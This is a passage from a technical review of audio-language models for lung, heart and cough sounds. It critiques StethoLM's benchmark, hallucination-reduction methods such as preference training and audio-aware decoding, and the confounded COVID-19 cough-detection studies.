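| Qwen2.5-Omni, right recording | 56.5 | 21.2% |
| MedGemma before training, no recording | 43.8 | 2.8% |

The developers conclude that StethoLM relies on a real match between sound and question, and doesn't just exploit patterns in the text. The first claim is right, because swapping the recordings turned at least 159 answers in every 1,000 from right to wrong, and would have changed nothing if the answers came from the questions alone. That is better evidence that a model uses the recording than anything published for CaReAQA.

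The second half doesn't follow, because StethoLM kept two thirds of its score when it was given the wrong patient's recording. Some of that score is luck, since normal/abnormal questions make up about a fifth of StethoBench. If half of them happen to have the same answer for both patients, they alone contribute about 11 of the 31.9 points. So it would be wrong to say that two thirds of StethoLM's correct answers don't depend on the sound. The remaining 20 or so points most likely come from hints in the questions and stock answers that are often right.

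The swap could also overstate StethoLM's ability to detect disease. Because the developers drew replacements from the whole test set, a question about a heart murmur might be paired with a recording of a cough. A model could fail that question simply because the recording was a cough, even if it couldn't tell a diseased heart from a healthy one.

A model given the right recording may be able to get the answer just by recognising which collection the recording came from. *Language Models as Semantic Teachers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a selection from ICBHI with 793 recordings from people with COPD and 35 from healthy people. A model that recognised ICBHI's equipment could write "COPD" every time and be right for 96% of these recordings. A stricter test would swap recordings between patients in the same collection who have different diagnoses, and check whether the answer changes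 to match the new recording. The StethoLM developers don't report such a test, and they don't break down the results of their own swap by type of task.

The StethoLM paper also compares StethoLM's 47.8% with the 2.8% MedGemma scored before training, and credits the 45-point difference to the audio. But StethoLM scored 28.5% with no audio, so 25.7 points of the difference came from training on StethoBench and 19.3 from the recording. Even 19.3 may be too high, because StethoLM had never trained without audio, and a model trained on the questions alone might well beat 28.5%.

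StethoLM with no recording also outscored every general model that had the recording, including the best of them, Qwen3-Omni, at 23.9%. As with CaReAQA, part of this lead must come from having learned what the benchmark's answers look like.

According to Wang and colleagues, MedGemma scored only 2.8% because it refused to answer questions about audio it had not received. After training, it answered them. The researchers link this change to earlier findings that adding images or audio to a language model can weaken its refusals. StethoBench probably weakened them further, since none of its seven tasks has "I can't tell" as the correct answer and every training example rewarded some kind of finding.

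The developers call this their most concerning result, because a sensor failure or a corrupted file could lead to a plausible diagnosis. Checking the signal level before the model runs could catch a silent file. It wouldn't catch a recording filed under the wrong patient's name, because that recording still contains heart and lung sounds.

General audio models have the same problem. In *HalluAudio* (2026), many produced fluent, specific transcripts of clips that contained no intelligible speech, though some declined or said they were unsure.

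### Questions that contain the answer

Wang and colleagues published seven examples of StethoLM doing well, and two of them name the disease in the question. One is "Explain the reasoning behind the diagnosis of asthma." A medical student could have written either the reference answer or StethoLM's without hearing the recording. The reference answer is that asthma involves a reversible narrowing of the airways, which can cause wheezing. StethoLM wrote that wheezing, a common finding in obstructive airway disease, indicates asthma.

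The other is a textbook question about which findings at the back right of the chest would support a diagnosis of COPD. A third example is a question about which of two recordings would prompt an echocardiogram, so the model can assume at least one of the hearts is abnormal.

The prompt "List three differential diagnoses for this cough" reveals much less about the expected answer. But StethoLM gave the same three conditions as the reference, in the same order: upper respiratory infection, acute bronchitis and irritant cough. The sound of a cough can't determine an exact list like that. More likely, GPT-4o often wrote this list for unremarkable coughs and StethoLM memorised it.

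Developers could find such questions automatically. Nam (2026), in *Learning from Audio-Dependency Errors*, ran a general audio model on training questions with normal, empty and shuffled audio, then sorted the questions by how the answers changed. This distinguishes questions the model can answer using only the text from those that need the right recording. Nam's questions were about general audio, but sorting StethoBench the same way would show how many of its 77,027 pairs resemble the one about asthma.

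### Sounds that GPT-4o deduced from the diagnosis

StethoBench's reference answers are a likely source of hallucinated findings. Wang and colleagues' published prompt for single lung recordings gives GPT-4o only the diagnosis and the position of the stethoscope. From these, GPT-4o has to write six question-answer pairs, including a summary or report and an explanation of the diagnosis. It therefore has to describe a recording without being told what sounds are on it.

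When GPT-4o is given the diagnosis "asthma", the obvious sound to mention is wheezing, but people with asthma often have clear lungs between attacks. If GPT-4o writes "wheezing" for someone whose lungs are clear, training rewards StethoLM for reporting a wheeze that isn't in the recording. The model learns to recognise the disease by whatever means it can and then list the sounds that usually go with it. To a clinician, the reported wheeze looks like evidence for the diagnosis, but the model inferred it from the diagnosis.

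The published prompt for comparing recordings gives GPT-4o only the two diagnoses and asks how the recordings differ. In one sample answer, the second recording "features coarse crackles suggestive of pneumonia". GPT-4o did get more information for some collections, since several published examples include labels such as "wheezing" or "crackles".

One of the developers, who has clinical training, checked 70 pairs against the labels, ten for each type of task:

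| Result | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 56 (80%) | |
| Over-elaborated | 11 (16%) | The label was crackles with severe pneumonia, and the answer added fluid and collapsed air sacs |
| Invented sound | 2 (3%) | The label was wheezing, and the answer added rhonchi |
| Contradiction | 1 (1%) | The label was no murmur, and the answer suggested a faulty valve |

Answers about differential diagnosis were the worst, with 6 of 10 accurate. About 3% of the 70 sampled pairs contained an invented sound. If that rate is typical of StethoBench, about 2,200 of its pairs contain one, but because the sample is small, the true number could be from about 300 to more than 7,000.

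The count also depends on how the reviewer defined the categories. In the pneumonia example, GPT-4o changed "crackles" to "coarse crackles". A person has to hear crackles to tell whether they are coarse or fine, so this too is an invented acoustic detail, but the reviewer classified the answer as over-elaboration. The reviewer compared the text with the labels, not with the recordings, so "accurate" here means faithful to the labels.

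A review of similar text found fewer problems. For *Language Models as Semantic Teachers*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write reports from labels and other recorded details, and told it to use only the information provided. A pulmonologist checked 50 reports and found unsupported details in 6 (12%), none of which contradicted the source. One report included the statement "no abnormalities in respiratory function", based on normal breath sounds at one place on the chest. That error worries a patient less than an invented crackle does, but it could falsely reassure a doctor.

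### What StethoLM gets wrong

Wang and colleagues list several kinds of failure. In one, StethoLM correctly described a harsh murmur lasting throughout the heart's contraction, but attributed it to a hole between the lower chambers instead of a leaking tricuspid valve. The two conditions produce similar murmurs, and the developers suggest that telling them apart takes other parts of the heart examination.

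In another case, StethoLM correctly reported that one cough was wet and the other dry, but it mixed up which was which. It made the same mistake when asked which of two recordings came from a person with COVID-19. For these tasks, the software joins two 4.5-second clips with a second of silence between them and compresses the result into four vectors, so the order of the clips is easy to lose. If a patient's lungs were clearing up, this error would make them appear to be getting worse.

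StethoLM also described a sniffle from one of the outside collections as "expiratory wheezing", which suggests narrowed airways. Sniffles are largely absent from its training data, and the model put the sound into a category that the data does include.

One example that the developers present as a success has a milder version of the problem. The reference answer for a lung recording was only "Abnormal." StethoLM wrote "Abnormal" and added that adventitious sounds (extra noises such as crackles and wheezes) suggested a respiratory disease. The developers regard this as helpful context. The addition may be true, but the reference does not support it, since breathing can also be abnormal because it is too quiet.

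### How much the score depends on the judge

Under its main instructions, the GPT-5 judge decides whether an answer "reasonably captures the key information" in the reference. It is told to ignore small omissions, but the instructions don't cover additions, so an answer that names the right disease and also reports a nonexistent crackle can still pass.

Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters by regrading 200 answers for each type of task with a stricter prompt, which told the judge to reject unsupported clinical claims. Scores moved by less than 5 points. This is only mildly reassuring, because the judge has no access to the recording. When the reference itself contains a wheeze that was only deduced, an answer that repeats it will look well supported.

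Changing the judge model had a much larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answers higher scores than GPT-5-mini did on every task. The score rose from 32.0% to 56.5% for reports and from 29.0% to 53.0% for differential diagnosis. Scores from a third judge, Qwen-Plus, were within 6 points of GPT-5-mini's.

Switching the judge from GPT-5-mini to Gemini raised scores by about 17 points on average across the seven tasks, slightly more than the 16 points StethoLM lost when it was given the wrong patient's recording. The developers used one judge for the recording test, so a change of judge did not cause the 16-point drop. But a more lenient judge might accept more of the vague answers StethoLM gives with the wrong recording, which would make the drop smaller.

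The developers' table doesn't quite support their claim that the order of the tasks stays consistent across judges, with differential diagnosis the hardest. With Gemini as the judge, comparing two recordings comes last, and detection falls from second place to fifth.

*MECAT* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for general audio. Similarity measures often fail to distinguish a vague description from a detailed, accurate one. Language-model judges are better at this, but their verdicts depend heavily on the model and the prompt. The StethoLM developers acknowledge that no clinician has checked their judge's verdicts, so nobody knows whether 32% or 56% is closer to a doctor's opinion of the reports.

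### Preference training, which did not help StethoLM

Researchers have proposed several ways to make audio-language models invent less. Wang and colleagues tried one of them on StethoLM. The other studies described here used everyday sounds, music or speech, so they give no direct evidence about stethoscope recordings.

In preference training, a developer takes two answers to the same question and adjusts the model to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Write $r(y)$ for the logarithm of how much more probable answer $y$ has become since this training began. The training tries to minimise

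$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_{\text{better}}) - r(y_{\text{worse}})\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The version that Wang and colleagues used, called mDPO, adds a comparison in which the answer stays the same and the recording changes. The model should give the answer a higher probability with the clean recording than with a damaged copy. In principle, this directly discourages answers that don't depend on the sound.

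The developers made about 2,400 pairs by having StethoLM write five answers to each of a set of training questions. In each pair, the answer with the highest BERTScore was treated as the better one and the answer with the lowest as the worse. StethoLM learned the preferences fairly well, favouring the better answer 78% of the time and the clean recording 71% of the time. But its judged accuracy on the test set fell from 47.8% to 45.9%.

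The developers mainly blame the lower scores on using BERTScore to pick the better answer. That is reasonable given BERTScore's known weaknesses, but it can't be the whole explanation, because BERTScore itself fell from 71.8 to 69.8 even though the training favoured answers that scored well on it. The developers don't report repeating the tests with missing and swapped recordings after this training, so the model may have become less likely to invent findings, which was the point of the method, even if it became less accurate overall.

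*Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Cosgrove, Grace and Wang, 2026) reports much better results with the same method on a general audio model. Accuracy rose by 14.0 points on one test and by 27.4 points on a test of whether a given sound was present. The method worked best when the clip was damaged by playing it backwards, masking some frequencies or adding noise. So the method can work, at least where a sound is clearly present or absent.

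### Comparing predictions with and without the recording

Another group of methods, called contrastive decoding, needs no further training. In the version for audio, which Hsu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*, the software runs the model twice for each token. One run has the real recording, and the other has silence of the same length. Each run gives every possible next token a score, and the software combines the two:

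$$s_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{recording}} - \alpha\,s_{\text{silence}}$$

A token that scores highly even with silence is probably coming from the question or from habit, so subtracting the silent score pushes it down. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that the question is "Are there crackles?" and $\alpha$ is 1 (the scores are made up for illustration):

| Next word | Score with recording | Score with silence | New score |
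|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| No | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Without the correction, the model assigns "yes" a probability of 62%. But it assigns "yes" an even higher probability when given silence, so the recording is evidence against crackles. The correction lowers the probability of "yes" to 27%.

Hsu and colleagues tested this on three models with yes/no questions about everyday sounds, along with a short instruction to focus on the audio. The table gives accuracy before and after, with $\alpha$ at 1. For one set of questions, the researchers picked the absent sounds at random, and for the other they picked absent sounds that often occur with those in the clip.

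| Model | Random absent sounds | Absent sounds that often co-occur |
|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-7B | 55.9% → 77.6% | 50.9% → 48.2% |
| SALMONN-13B | 61.5% → 74.9% | 53.2% → 51.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 56.8% → 76.2% | 48.7% → 46.0% |

The method helped a lot on questions about random sounds. On questions about sounds that often occur together, accuracy started near chance (50%) and got slightly worse. Hsu and colleagues emphasise the F1 for "no", which improved in every case. On the harder questions, it improved because the models said "no" more often, not because they had become better at telling when to say it. Questions about body sounds are more like these harder ones. When GPT-4o added a sound to StethoBench's text, it put rhonchi next to wheezing, which is the kind of pairing that a model is likely to accept.

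*TAD* (Chang, Si and colleagues, 2026) refined the method for yes/no questions. It measures how much the real recording raises the model's preference for "yes" compared with silence, and penalises "yes" if the increase is too small. When Qwen2-Audio was asked about randomly chosen absent sounds, the penalty cut its wrong "yes" answers from 73% to 14%. But the share of real sounds to which it wrongly answered "no" rose from 8% to 16%. That trade-off is good for everyday sounds but might be bad in a screening clinic, where missing a murmur could mean missing valve disease. The penalty also applies only to the first word of the answer, so it can't stop a model from inventing details later in a paragraph.

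*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to free-text diagnosis. It has 12,000 open-ended questions designed to make a model invent something, such as how many times a cat meows in a clip that contains only a doorbell. "What type of murmur is present?" has the same kind of false premise when there is no murmur. The grader accepted any answer that corrected the false premise or expressed uncertainty. All ten models often failed. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google released in August 2026, gave unsupported answers 36.5% of the time.

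Soi and colleagues then applied audio-aware decoding to the eight models that allowed it. The overall rate fell for all eight. It fell from 50.5% to 32.8% for Kimi-Audio but barely fell for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose rate on questions about the content of clips without speech or music rose from 50.6% to 64.4%. A developer would therefore have to test the method on each model and each kind of sound.

*How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the uneven results. It sorts three models' wrong answers by type and counts how many the two best methods of this kind corrected. For Qwen2.5-Omni, these methods fixed 41% of the errors where the model claimed to hear no audio and 34% of those where it was guessing. They fixed only 19% of confident wrong answers given without reasons and 23% of those backed by specific evidence. The other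 two models' errors were almost all confident ones, and these models gained little.

StethoLM's published failures are also confident, which suggests that subtracting the diagnosis it gives without audio would help only a little. But that diagnosis is generic, whereas Qwen2.5-Omni often gives a hesitant answer when audio is missing. Subtraction might therefore suit StethoLM well, or it might make the model less likely to diagnose common diseases in patients who have them. The developers could test this without retraining the model.

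### Teaching a model which sounds are absent

Most training text mentions only the sounds that are in a recording. In *Teaching Audio-Aware Large Language Models What Does Not Hear*, Kuan and Lee (2025) trained one version of a model only on descriptions of present sounds. For a second version, they kept the number of examples the same but replaced half of the descriptions with lists of absent sounds, such as a barking dog in a clip of a woman talking near running water. On a hallucination test with everyday sounds, the first version was 66.3% accurate and the second was 77.5% accurate.

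It also mattered which model wrote the training text. Kuan and Lee had the language model inside their system write its own training descriptions. When they used text from a more capable model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, accuracy with the same mix of present and absent sounds was only 52.6%. StethoLM is built on MedGemma, but GPT-4o wrote StethoBench, so the same mismatch may affect StethoLM, although nobody has tested this.

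The method is harder to apply to body sounds. A clip with no dog tag almost certainly contains no dog, but a lung recording with no crackle label may still contain faint crackles, because listeners disagree and some collections record only the diagnosis. Treating a missing label as proof that a sound is absent could teach a model to deny real findings. Silent recordings avoid this problem because they certainly contain no crackles. Developers could train the model on silent or badly damaged recordings paired with an answer that declines to give a diagnosis, which might restore some of the refusals that MedGemma lost.

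### Why a model can use the recording and still invent a sound

All of these remedies assume that a model invents sounds because it gives too little attention to the recording. Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *From Attention to Semantics*. A language model uses attention to weigh the parts of its input when it chooses the next token, and researchers can measure how much of that attention goes to the audio. Sun's team had Audio Flamingo 3 describe 495 everyday clips and compared the sounds it reported correctly with those it invented. On average, the model gave the audio similar amounts of attention in both cases.

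The difference was in how the model had represented the audio. For each reported sound, the researchers took the internal vectors the model had attended to most and found the most similar vectors from ordinary text. In one clip with running water, the vectors behind "water flows" matched text about water. The model also reported a bleating goat, but the vectors behind that report matched text about something else. The model had therefore used the recording for both reports, but the part it used for the goat did not support that report.

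This weakens one piece of StethoLM's evidence. Wang and colleagues published an attention map from one small part of the model, which shows the words of an answer attending to the four audio vectors. They say the map confirms that the model actively processes the sound. The model may well do so, but if StethoLM behaves like Audio Flamingo 3, the map could look much the same for an invented crackle as for a real one.

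Sun and colleagues used this finding to build a detector that flags a reported sound when its meaning doesn't match the audio's. On real-world clips described by Audio Flamingo 3, 86% of the sounds it flagged were invented, and it caught 66% of all the invented ones. It was less precise with the other two models.

They then tried to remove the invented sounds by silencing the parts of the clip that had led to them and having the model describe it again. In the clip with the goat, the new description left out the goat but also the water, which was real. So they protected the parts that supported real sounds before silencing the rest. This lowered Audio Flamingo 3's rate of invented sounds from 22.7% to 14.9%, compared with 20.6% for audio-aware decoding. Step-Audio 2 mini's rate hardly changed, and its descriptions left out more of the real sounds.

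Sun and colleagues' method depends on linking each reported sound to a specific part of the recording. StethoLM compresses ten seconds of audio into four vectors, while a fine crackle lasts about five milliseconds. Even if the detector flagged a crackle as invented, it probably could not identify which moment a clinician should listen to again.

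## COVID-19 cough tests: high accuracy that came from who was recorded

Attempts to detect COVID-19 from coughs recorded at home are the best-documented example of models that use the wrong features of a recording. Many models reached high accuracy, but a large UK study later traced most of its own models' accuracy to how it had recruited participants. Developers now use the same UK recordings to train models that write diagnoses.

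### Near-perfect results in 2020

*COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings* (Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana, 2020) describes a test built at MIT. In April and May 2020 the team collected coughs through a public website, where volunteers recorded themselves on a phone or computer and answered ten multiple-choice questions about their age, sex, country, symptoms and diagnosis. The diagnosis could come from an official test, a doctor or the volunteer's own judgement. The team used all of the roughly 2,660 volunteers with COVID-19 and randomly drew the same number without it. They trained a neural network on 4,256 of these people and tested it on the other 1,064.

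Among volunteers with an official test result, the network had a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. Among people without symptoms, it detected every infection, with a specificity of 83.2%. Laguarta and colleagues suggested using it for daily screening of students, workers and commuters. Even if these figures were accurate, such screening would have produced many false alarms. If 10 of every 1,000 people without symptoms were infected, the test would flag all 10 along with about 166 uninfected people.

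The result for people without symptoms is also hard to reconcile with the paper's entry conditions, which include having symptoms that continued until the recording.

Laguarta and colleagues first trained what they called the network's "lungs and respiratory tract" component to tell from a cough whether the person spoke English or Spanish, which it did with 86% accuracy. It then contributed more to detecting COVID-19 than the network's other pre-trained components. If the infected volunteers came disproportionately from particular countries, a network like this could score well by recognising where people came from. The team drew the uninfected volunteers at random, although they could have used the questionnaire's data on country and symptoms to match them to the infected ones.

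There is no proof that this explains the MIT result, but many other groups published similar results. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022) counted 93 papers by July 2022 that reported evidence for detecting COVID-19 from sound. Of these, 44 had a main score above 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

### What the area under the curve measures

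Most of these papers report model performance as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The model gives each recording a number, and people above some threshold count as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more infections (higher sensitivity) but also flags more uninfected people (a higher false-positive rate). The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold.

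The AUC also has a simpler meaning. Pick one infected and one uninfected person at random. If $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the model's scores for them, then

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_+ = s_-)$$

The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen infected person above a randomly chosen uninfected one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. For a test with only two possible results, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

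The AUC is convenient for comparing studies because it does not change when infection becomes rarer, but it does depend on the kind of people in each group. Distinguishing hospital patients with severe COVID-19 from healthy students is much easier than working out which of two people with cold symptoms has COVID-19, even with the same model.

### How the UK study recruited 67,842 people

Between March 2021 and March 2022, Coppock and colleagues worked with the UK Health Security Agency to invite adults who had recently taken a swab test to record themselves on a web page. Each person read out "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea", breathed out sharply three times, coughed once and then coughed three times in a row. The researchers linked the recordings to results from PCR tests, which detect the virus's genetic material, rather than relying on people's own reports of infection.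 After quality checks they had 67,842 participants, of whom 23,514 had tested positive.

The participants came from NHS Test and Trace, the national testing service, and REACT-1, a survey that tested random samples of the population whether or not they felt ill. The vast majority of Test and Trace users took a test because they had symptoms, while REACT-1 supplied a higher proportion of uninfected people. As a result, 96% of the infected people in the combined sample had symptoms, but only 27% of the uninfected people did.

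COVID-19 causes coughs and sore throats, so some difference in symptoms between infected and uninfected people is natural, but the recruitment exaggerated it. Many infected people have no symptoms, and they rarely reached the study because they had little reason to seek a test. People with a cough from an ordinary cold were also scarcer relative to healthy people than they would be at a testing centre. Symptoms were therefore a confounder, linked to both the recording and the diagnosis, and a model trained on this sample could score well by detecting any respiratory illness rather than COVID-19 specifically.

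One of the researchers said in Healthcare in Europe's *Study shows lack of reliability* that the model had learned that symptoms in the audio meant COVID-19 and that "no respiratory symptoms means Covid-free".

### The fall from 0.85 to 0.62

Coppock and colleagues fixed their analysis plan in advance. They first divided the participants randomly into training and test groups, as in most earlier papers. Their best model, a neural network already trained on general audio, had an AUC of 0.846 on recordings of the spoken sentence.

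The researchers then built a matched test set. Matching means choosing infected and uninfected people who are alike in every respect that might be audible, apart from the infection. They grouped people by recruitment source, ten-year age band, gender and six yes/no items: cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and any symptom at all. They kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people in each group, so that hearing that someone has a cough doesn't help to guess the test result. For example, exactly half of the women in their thirties from Test and Trace who had a cough and a sore throat but nothing else on the list were infected.

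The matched set had 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, and the AUC on it was 0.619 (95% confidence interval 0.594 to 0.644). The table shows the same drop for every type of recording. The last two columns come from the same trained model, so they differ only in the choice of test participants.

| Recording | Random split | New places and groups, unmatched | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentence | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.619 |
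| Three coughs | 0.809 | 0.750 | 0.577 |
| One cough | 0.790 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Exhalations | 0.750 | 0.701 | 0.581 |

The middle column shows that a model can do well in external validation while still relying on a confounder. For that test, Coppock and colleagues held back people from particular locations, ethnic groups and first languages, and the model still had an AUC of 0.800. They also tested the model on people who joined after 29 November 2021, later than anyone in its training data, and the AUC was 0.818. The study had recruited the new participants in the same way, so the confounder was still there, even though either result would normally count as good evidence that a model works on new patients. When the researchers matched the later group as well, the AUC fell to 0.621.

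Coppock and colleagues tested whether the model did badly only because it had learned a shortcut that no longer worked. They trained a new model on 5,198 matched people, among whom the shortcut was unavailable. Its AUC on the matched test set was 0.635, barely higher than the original model's. The new training set was much smaller than the original, so a model trained on a larger matched set might do somewhat better.

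### Asking people whether they have symptoms

Matching on cough makes the 0.62 an underestimate of how well the model would do in practice. COVID-19 causes coughing, so a model that detects infection through the cough is using a real effect of the disease, and matching removes that effect. But patients already know whether they have a cough, and asking them takes almost no effort.

Coppock and colleagues calculated how well one yes/no question, "any symptoms?", would separate infected from uninfected people in three kinds of sample. The last column gives their audio model's AUC in a test set with about the same mix of symptoms.

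| Sample | Infected people with symptoms | Uninfected people with symptoms | AUC of the question | AUC of the audio model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recruited | 96% | 27% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| General population | 65% | 20% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Matched | 93% | 93% | 0.50 | 0.62 |

In the first two rows, a neural network given a recording did no better than a single question. The simplest explanation for why their scores fell together is that the network was detecting only symptoms, though the agreement does not prove this.

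The second row is the most relevant to screening. To simulate a general population, the researchers selected participants so that symptoms were as common as they would be outside the study, and balanced the groups by age and gender. They also tested a standard statistical model that used a fuller checklist of symptoms, age, gender, ethnicity and smoking. The checklist had an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for the audio and 0.787 for the two combined.

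The checklist also outscored the audio models on recordings from another group's COVID-19 study, with 0.81 against 0.66 and 0.68. An earlier and much less noticed paper, *Artificial intelligence enabled preliminary diagnosis for COVID-19 from voice cues and questionnaires* (Shimon, Shafat and colleagues, 2021), had also reported higher accuracy from six questions about symptoms (83%) than from coughs and a spoken vowel (80%).

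An improvement from 0.757 to 0.787 could still matter if it led to better decisions. Coppock and colleagues estimated this by putting infections prevented and the burden of isolation on one scale. Let $\pi$ be the share of people who are infected, $R$ the number of infections that each would go on to cause, and $\varepsilon$ the cost of isolating one person, measured in infections. In the simplest version, everyone who tests positive isolates and a false negative does no additional harm. The average benefit per person tested is then

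$$B = \pi R \times \text{sens} - \varepsilon\,\big[\pi \times \text{sens} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{spec})\big]$$

If the symptom question is used in a general population where 2% of people are infected, with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 80%, then 13 infected and 196 uninfected people out of 1,000 would isolate. With $R$ equal to 1, this would prevent 13 infections. If each isolation does as much harm as 0.02 infections, the total harm is equivalent to about 4 infections, and the test is worthwhile. If each does as much harm as 0.2 infections, the total is about 42, and it would be better not to test.

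When the researchers compared the checklist with the checklist plus audio in this way, neither was always better. Which was better depended on how common infection was, how fast it was spreading and how burdensome isolation was. So the gain in AUC, though statistically clear, was not a clear reason to ask people for a recording.

### Is there any real signal left?

An AUC of 0.62 is above chance, and adding the audio to the checklist improved predictions slightly, so the recordings contained some information that the yes/no answers did not. That information could be a sound specific to COVID-19, but it could also be the severity of a cough, a symptom that someone forgot to report, or background noise that differed between people recording in different circumstances.

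Coppock and colleagues tested in two ways whether classifiers were detecting COVID-19 itself. First, they replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. This removes any effect of the virus, so the score of a model that had detected only COVID-19 should fall to 0.5. A simple classifier fell from 0.60 to 0.55, which suggests that part of its score came from something other than the infection. Second, they removed infected people whom a classifier could identify using only the main ways in which uninfected people's recordings differ from one another. The neural network's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, was then 51%. Removing cases that a classifier gets right tends to lower the score anyway, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers call the analysis inconclusive.

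Later work has reported higher scores but has not settled the question. In *Language Models as Semantic Teachers*, Wang and colleagues adjusted an audio encoder so that its representation of each recording resembled a language model's representation of a written report. About 70% of those reports came from the UK study's participants. The adjusted encoder, AcuLa, reached an AUC of 0.698 on UK exhalations and 0.730 on UK coughs, better than the other pre-trained encoders tested. But the test set had 840 infected and 1,660 uninfected people, roughly the proportions in the whole study, so it was not matched like the one Coppock and colleagues built. Coppock and colleagues' own models scored higher than AcuLa on unmatched exhalations (0.750) and coughs (0.790), though with far more training data, and most of their advantage over chance disappeared with matching.

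Wang and colleagues' largest gain was on CoughVID, a crowdsourced collection of coughs, where the AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.89. This test was not matched either, with 547 positive recordings and 5,628 negative ones. The gain would be impressive if it remained after matching. The evidence so far is compatible with either a weak COVID-19 signature in the voice or breath or no signature at all.

### The same recordings in free-text models

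The UK recordings were unusually valuable because there were so many of them and they came with PCR results, and developers of free-text models have used them heavily. They account for 8,089,056 of the 8,996,137 question-answer pairs in RA-QA, and three other collections from the pandemic bring the total to 96%. RA-QA's published experiments depend on the UK recordings much less, since Bertolino and colleagues used only 1,962 UK pairs, about 1% of their selection. But anyone who trains on the full collection will be using data mostly from a study with a known confounder. The open release of the UK recordings also omits the spoken sentence, which gave Coppock and colleagues their best matched result. It keeps the coughs and exhalations, which had matched AUCs below 0.6.

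The UK study supplies 13,356 of StethoBench's 77,027 pairs and CoughVID supplies 9,844, together 30%. Wang and colleagues give one of the COVID-19 pairs as an example of StethoLM doing well. The question is "What type of sound is this?", and the reference answer is "The patient likely has covid-19 based on the exhalation sound." StethoLM wrote almost the same sentence, with "pattern" in place of "sound".

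An answer to that question would be "an exhalation", but the reference answer gives a diagnosis and a false reason for it. If the recording came from the UK study, the diagnosis came from a swab, and nobody had recognised COVID-19 by listening to the breath. A confounded label may be wrong even when the output is fixed, but putting it in a sentence can also turn it into an explanation. A reader would naturally take "based on the exhalation sound" to mean that the sound is known to indicate the disease.

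StethoLM's developers found signs of this problem among the model's failures. In one case, the reference answer was mild COVID-19, on the grounds that a dry cough is typical. StethoLM's answer was that the dry cough supported an upper respiratory infection. Either answer is a guess from the cough alone, since, as the developers note, many conditions cause a dry cough. They add that the model seems not to have learned a reliable acoustic signature of COVID-19.

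### What 69.6% could mean

Wang and colleagues also used StethoLM as a COVID-19 test. It wrote a report on each recording, and separate software picked the possible label closest in meaning to the report. Accuracy was 69.6% for exhalations and 63.5% for coughs. The developers say StethoLM had never been trained on these labels, but StethoBench's training data include answers about COVID-19 in recordings from the same UK study.

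The StethoLM paper doesn't report what share of the people tested were infected, so its 69.6% accuracy on exhalations is hard to interpret. The AcuLa paper, which shares two authors with it, has UK exhalation and cough tasks in which about a third of people were infected. If StethoLM's test had the same mix, a program that always answered "not infected" would be right 66.4% of the time. StethoLM would then be about three percentage points more accurate than that program on exhalations and three points less accurate on coughs.

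If instead half the people were infected, 69.6% would be well above chance and slightly better than the 66.0% balanced accuracy that Coppock and colleagues' best exhalation model reached on a random split. But the same type of model reached only 55.3% on the matched test set. The UK study therefore gives reason to expect that a model that detects symptoms rather than infection would score well on an unmatched test.

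The StethoLM paper seems to compare accuracy with AUC when it presents its exhalation result as a clear win over CLAP, a general audio model. It lists CLAP's accuracy as 56.5% on UK exhalations and 64.8% on UK coughs, but the AcuLa paper gives the same digits as AUCs, 0.565 and 0.648. With a third of people infected, always answering "not infected" has an accuracy of 66.4% and an AUC of 0.5, so StethoLM's accuracy of 69.6% is not necessarily better than an AUC of 0.565.

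### Testing a sound against a few questions

According to Coppock and colleagues, a useful acoustic sign of COVID-19 would have to be caused by the disease, be something people can't notice for themselves, and be common in infected people but rare in others. Most COVID-19 papers addressed only the third property, and measured it in samples where symptoms could serve as a proxy for infection.

Because of the second property, any diagnosis from a body sound should be tested against what the patient could simply be asked. A developer would compare three versions of a model on the same people: one given the answers to a short questionnaire, one given the recording and one given both. The version with both has to beat the questionnaire-only version by enough to change decisions, among patients like those who will use the model. This comparison is easy to run on a free-text model because the answers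 can go into the prompt as text. The UK data include each participant's symptoms, so developers who train on them could run it without collecting anything new.

The right questions depend on the disease. For COPD they would cover age, smoking and breathlessness, and for valve disease they would cover age, sex and previous heart attacks. Davidsen and colleagues found that the last three factors greatly affect how likely a murmur is to mean disease. A recording can add much more for a murmur than for a cough, because patients can't report their own murmurs but have usually noticed that they are coughing.

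## Recordings from elsewhere: StethoLM's outside datasets and the ResAppDx trials

In the UK cough study, a model's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.62 when the researchers changed which people were in the test set. A move to another hospital can change much more, including the equipment, the patients' ages, the mix of diseases and what doctors mean by a diagnosis. StethoLM's developers tested it on four collections of recordings from elsewhere. ResApp Health, an Australian company, tried a children's cough test, developed at hospitals in Perth, at three hospitals in the United States. Both lost a lot of accuracy.

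### StethoLM on four outside datasets

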